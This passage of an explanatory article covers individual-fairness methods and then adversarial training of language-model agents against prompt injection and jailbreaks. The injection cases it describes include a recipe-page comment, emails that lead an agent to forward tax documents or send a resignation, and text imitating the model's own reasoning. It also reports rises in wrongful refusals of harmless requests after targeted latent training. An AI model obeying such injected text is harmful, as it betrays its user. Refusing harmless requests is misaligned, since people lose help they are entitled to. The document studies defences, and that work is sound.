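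SenSR captures part of this effect, because its learned direction includes features correlated with the attribute. But a feature can be correlated with the attribute without being affected by it. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, use an explicit causal model instead. In this model, each feature is a function of its causes plus a part specific to the individual. To build a person's twin, the program keeps the individual parts, changes the protected attribute and recalculates every feature the attribute affects, directly or indirectly. The permitted changes are then small adjustments to the person's data or to the data of any twin.

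On Adult Income, plain adversarial training on these changes left the share of people whose twin got a different answer at 18%, the same as with ordinary training. Ehyaei and colleagues lowered it to 3% with CAPIFY, which adds the loss on the worst twin to the ordinary loss and penalises sharp changes in the loss nearby. Accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the share fell from 17% to 1% and accuracy from 68% to 63%. The researchers acknowledge that CAPIFY doesn't guarantee fairness. The twins also depend on the causal model being right, and people seldom know the right model and often disagree about it.

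Even a correct causal model does not settle which effects of a protected attribute are acceptable. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that a linear classifier treats all twins alike only if the protected attribute has no total effect on the score, counting every route. The hiring program probably could not meet that standard while using unadjusted college rank. Some employers would defend college rank as a qualification, and others would see it as a stand-in for ethnicity.

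In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ask for that decision in advance. Their method is for models trained on data that several institutions hold separately, such as a bank and an employer. A written policy sorts features into those the protected attribute doesn't affect, those through which it may legitimately act, and forbidden proxies. The method builds twins by editing only the permitted features, and training penalises any change in the prediction. Across datasets on credit, health care and criminal justice, this lowered the share of flipped decisions by up to 98% compared with other methods. Wasif and colleagues describe their contribution as enforcing a policy rather than choosing it.

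### Equal treatment and group gaps

A model can treat any two people who differ only in sex or race the same way and still produce very different results for two groups. Suppose a lender approves all applicants with a certain qualification and no others, and 50% of men and 30% of women have it. Changing only an applicant's sex would not change the decision, but the approval rates for men and women are 20 points apart.

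In the income results, deleting the sensitive directions from the inputs made the answers perfectly consistent across sex and race but left a gender gap of 14.5 points. Adversarial debiasing cut the gap to 8.2 points, but its answers were less consistent than those of the ordinary network. SenSR and SenSeI improved on the ordinary network in both respects, probably because they treat many of the differences between men and women in the data as irrelevant, including some that help to predict income. The more of these differences a developer trains the model to ignore, the smaller the gap should become, and the more accuracy the model is likely to lose.

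## Language-model agents trained against hostile instructions

A language model that works as an agent reads a lot of material its user didn't write. To book a flight or sort an inbox, it opens web pages, emails and files, any of which may contain text planted to mislead it. Developers now train agents to resist such text, often using a second language model to write the attacks.

### What changes when the input is text

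Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a bread recipe on a web page, and someone has left a comment below the recipe instructing any AI reading it to praise a certain brand of flour. The comment is a prompt injection, and it succeeds if the agent adds the praise. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more harmful case, in which a user wants a summary of unread emails and one of them leads the agent to forward tax documents to a stranger.

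Both are indirect injections, because the hostile text reaches the agent through material it reads. In a direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's order to keep a password secret. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the model to give harmful help it should refuse.

The limit on pixel changes used in image attacks has no equivalent for language-model agents, because the size of a change to a text is a poor guide to its effect. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas an agent asked to summarise a recipe page should still summarise the recipe after an attacker adds whole paragraphs to the page. Failure is also harder to detect than a wrong label, because a program or another model has to judge whether the agent took an improper action or gave an improper answer, perhaps after dozens of steps.

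Attacks on language models are harder to search for too. PGD changes each pixel value slightly, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words and can't be changed by small amounts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. Developers can use a language model to search these strings, or avoid the search by altering the numbers that represent words inside the model being trained.

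### The browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI's Atlas browser has an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it had trained a language model to attack this agent using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The attacker drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker can revise the draft several times before submitting it. It has an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

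In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks it found, prioritizing those that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It gave no success rates from before or after the training. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

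### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea to many kinds of agent. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training by self-play, in which the attacker and several defender models learn at the same time. GPT-Red starts as a copy of GPT-5.5, and each round goes as follows.

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack (such as one email or one search result) and a goal, such as getting the defender to delete a folder.
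2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the outcome and revises the draft.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks give it zero reward if it breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the task.
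6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

This setup resembles the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training, except that the inner search for attacks is done by a model that improves with training. The defender has to finish its task because it could otherwise resist every attack by doing nothing.

In early runs with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on one narrow class of attack. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses gave it an incentive to probe each one. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others.

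They also ran a controlled comparison using a smaller model. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker could test and revise its drafts. This is better evidence for self-play than any comparison between OpenAI's products, which differ in many other ways.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its attacker, GPT-Red, broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. Part of the gap comes from testing draft attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test.

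### The sixfold fall in failures

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training the three GPT-5.6 models. The largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

OpenAI doesn't name the earlier model or report the size of the test or either failure rate, so the sixfold fall could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the earlier model as GPT-5.5, but the dates don't fit. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.5's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, came out on 23 April, less than three months before the GPT-Red announcement on 15 July.

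The earlier model had probably trained against a weaker version of GPT-Red. OpenAI says it has used such versions in every production model since GPT-5.3, while Wallace and colleagues date the practice to GPT-5.2. The sixfold fall is therefore probably the difference between two adversarially trained models. Neither account compares GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so the share of the improvement due to GPT-Red is unknown. OpenAI describes the computation required only in relative terms, as about the same as for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model.

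Other tests come with figures. The first two rows below are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which gives results for Sol, and the third is from Wallace and colleagues:

| Test | Attacks resisted, GPT-5.1 | Attacks resisted, GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Known injections in connected apps, such as email | 64.9% | 100.0% |
| Stronger injections in search results and other tools | 42.3% | 91.0% |
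| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | 5.2% | 95.9% |

An early version of GPT-Red discovered the attacks in the last row, which contain text that looks like the model's own private reasoning. The model may follow this text as if it were its own reasoning. The first test has become too easy to be useful. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August update to ChatGPT, Sol again scores 100%, but the older models in the comparison score at least 99.8%.

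Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Indirect injections worked far more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates of 3.77% against Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% against the two smaller models, Terra and Luna. These are rates per attempt, and an attacker may try many times. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 54% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an attack that fails once may keep failing, but a persistent attacker still has a better chance than the rate per attempt.

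### Attacks unlike those in training

GPT-5.6 was weaker against unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the less effective half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the more effective half. They also held back one dataset from each kind of task, and all tasks for coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but the failure rates are still far above one in 2,000.

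The model resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for the 2025 competition. This is limited evidence of robustness, because they wrote those attacks against older models, and adaptive attacks on image classifiers have broken many defences that passed fixed tests. When GPT-Red adapted its attacks to GPT-5.6 in similar scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. But GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks, so a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses that it misses.

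Protection against injections also didn't carry over to jailbreaks. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-5.5, and GPT-Red had done less training on jailbreaks than on injections. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol and credits the improvement partly to new training techniques.

Developers can also add safeguards outside the model. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests, attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the attacks and tasks differ.

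### Training the attacker and agent together in ARLAS

Published figures for smaller models make it easier to isolate the effect of training. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARLAS, which trains one attacker and one agent on simulated web tasks. The agent holds invented private details, such as a password, and the attacker tries to make the agent reveal them by adding text to each page.

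If the agent leaks a detail, the attacker gets a reward of +1 and the agent gets −1. If the agent completes the task, the rewards are reversed. If it does neither, both get −1. The agent therefore can't do well by refusing every task, and the attacker gains nothing by merely disrupting the work.

The program runs each task 16 times and compares each run's reward with the group's average. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the agent succeeds 12 times and fails four times. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so every action in a successful run gets a weight of (1 − 0.5)/0.87 = 0.58, and every action in a failed run gets −1.73. Training makes actions with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If all 16 runs end the same way, the program discards them because they don't show which actions were better.

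An agent that trains only against the latest attacker may forget how to resist earlier ones. In ARLAS, the agent trains against attackers drawn at random from all earlier versions, while the attacker always trains against the latest agent.

Wang and colleagues then tested the agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks and attacks that the agents had not trained on. The results for Gemma3 12B, a small open model from Google, were:

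| Further training | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Task practice without an attacker | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Attacks written and revised by fixed models | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| ARLAS, latest attacker only | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| SPAG, an earlier self-play method | 5.4% | 26.2% |

With ARLAS, successful attacks on an agent using Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 1.6% to 1.4%, and completed tasks rose from 30.2% to 31.2%. The gains are small, but the training improved robustness without reducing useful work.

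Wang and colleagues conclude that training against earlier attackers is critical, because ARLAS without them didn't reduce successful attacks on AgentDojo. But SPAG, which they adapted to the same tasks, doesn't use earlier attackers and did as well there as the full ARLAS method. Their evidence is stronger on web tasks like those used in training, where ARLAS produced the safest agent of all the methods.

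### Changing the numbers behind the words

Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over text. A language model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels, with a limit ε on the size of the change to each token's embedding. The training objective is:

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\right]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

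The first term covers harmful requests. E(x) is the request's embeddings, and δ* is the permitted change to them that makes a harmful answer most likely. Training lowers the probability of that answer relative to a safe one. The second term trains the model to give good answers to ordinary requests, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The altered embeddings usually don't match any real words, so it isn't obvious why they should protect a model against real text. In April 2026, Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offered an explanation based on a simplified language model. The model sees N worked examples of a linear relationship and has to predict the next answer. An attacker may change each of the last M examples by up to ρ. Fu and Wang prove that the model's error under attack, R, has an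 upper limit of the form

$$R \le O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

Each σ is a singular value of the embedding matrix and measures how much the matrix stretches inputs in a particular direction. The training limit ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger ε lowers the upper limit on error. If the smallest singular value is 1, raising ε from 1 to 2 increases the denominator from 2 to 17. But training with a larger ε may also change the singular values, and lowering the upper limit doesn't guarantee a lower error. The theorem makes the protection plausible, but it covers linear prediction, and applying it to jailbreaks relies on an analogy.

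The formula also suggests that very large and very small singular values are harmful. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty for uneven singular values and tested training with and without it on six models. The attack in this table, GCG, searches for tokens to append to a harmful request. Usefulness is the share of ordinary answers that a judge model prefers to those of an older reference model:

| Model | GCG success: before → continuous → with penalty | Usefulness: before → continuous → with penalty |
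|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% → 16.4% | 76.9% → 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% → 7.6% | 91.0% → 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% → 15.6% | 86.7% → 67.5% → 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% → 2.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% → 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% → 16.8% | 91.1% → 77.1% → 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% → 16.0% | 64.0% → 41.8% → 40.4% |

Continuous training is quick, taking about 16 minutes for Mistral-7B, and it made every model harder to jailbreak with GCG. But it also made every model less useful, with Mistral-7B losing 75 points. The penalty preserved much more usefulness in Vicuna-7B and some in Mistral-7B, but Llama-3.1-8B became considerably less useful with it.

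These results only weakly support the theory. Fu and Wang set α to 0.5 without the penalty and 0.1 with it, so training with the penalty put much less weight on safety, which alone could have preserved usefulness. They also found that changing the penalty's strength made little difference.

### Wrongful refusals

Latent adversarial training makes similar changes deeper in the model, to the numbers that pass between its layers. In the targeted version, the search looks for a change that leads the model towards one fixed harmful answer, and training then teaches the model to refuse despite the change. A model that practises refusing may also start to refuse harmless requests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, measured this with OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:

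| Model | Wrongful refusals before | After targeted training | After Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.58% | 21.51% | 12.48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.97% | 38.44% | 19.52% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21% | 4.67% | 4.15% |

Targeted training roughly quadrupled wrongful refusals in all three models. It also gave little protection against attacks that disguise a request as code. On a scale where higher scores mean more harmful answers, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 49.9 to 6.9 under the GCG attack, but only from 23.3 to 19.9 under the code-based attack.

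Chen and colleagues blame the fixed target, which exposes the model to only one kind of harmful behaviour. Their method searches for many changes at once and rewards those that shift the model's later layers strongly and in different directions. The reward is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, so two shifts of length 1 score 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. This method lowered the score under the code-based attack to 6.3. Training on the 64 most different changes worked as well as training on all 512, which supports the view that variety matters more than number.

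The method also caused fewer wrongful refusals than targeted training. But its training data included 1,000 other requests from OR-Bench, so it might do less well on harmless requests of a different kind.

It isn't clear how much of the rise in refusals comes from the adversarial changes, since a model might refuse more after any training on refusals. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 became more robust without harm to its normal capabilities, and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests by default. It gives no refusal rates.

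An average refusal rate also doesn't show whose requests are refused. For example, if a tenth of requests are in languages other than English, a model that wrongly refuses 20% of all requests could be wrongly refusing 18% of those in English and 38% of the rest. Chen and colleagues tested attacks in several languages, but in those tests they measured harmful answers, not refusals of harmless requests. None of these experiments isolates adversarial training as a cause of unequal refusals between languages, dialects or groups of people.

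A suitable test would give a model equivalent harmless requests from each group before and after adversarial training. It would also need a control model trained on the same refusals without adversarial changes. Chen and colleagues trained such a control for Qwen2.5-7B, but used it to study robustness.
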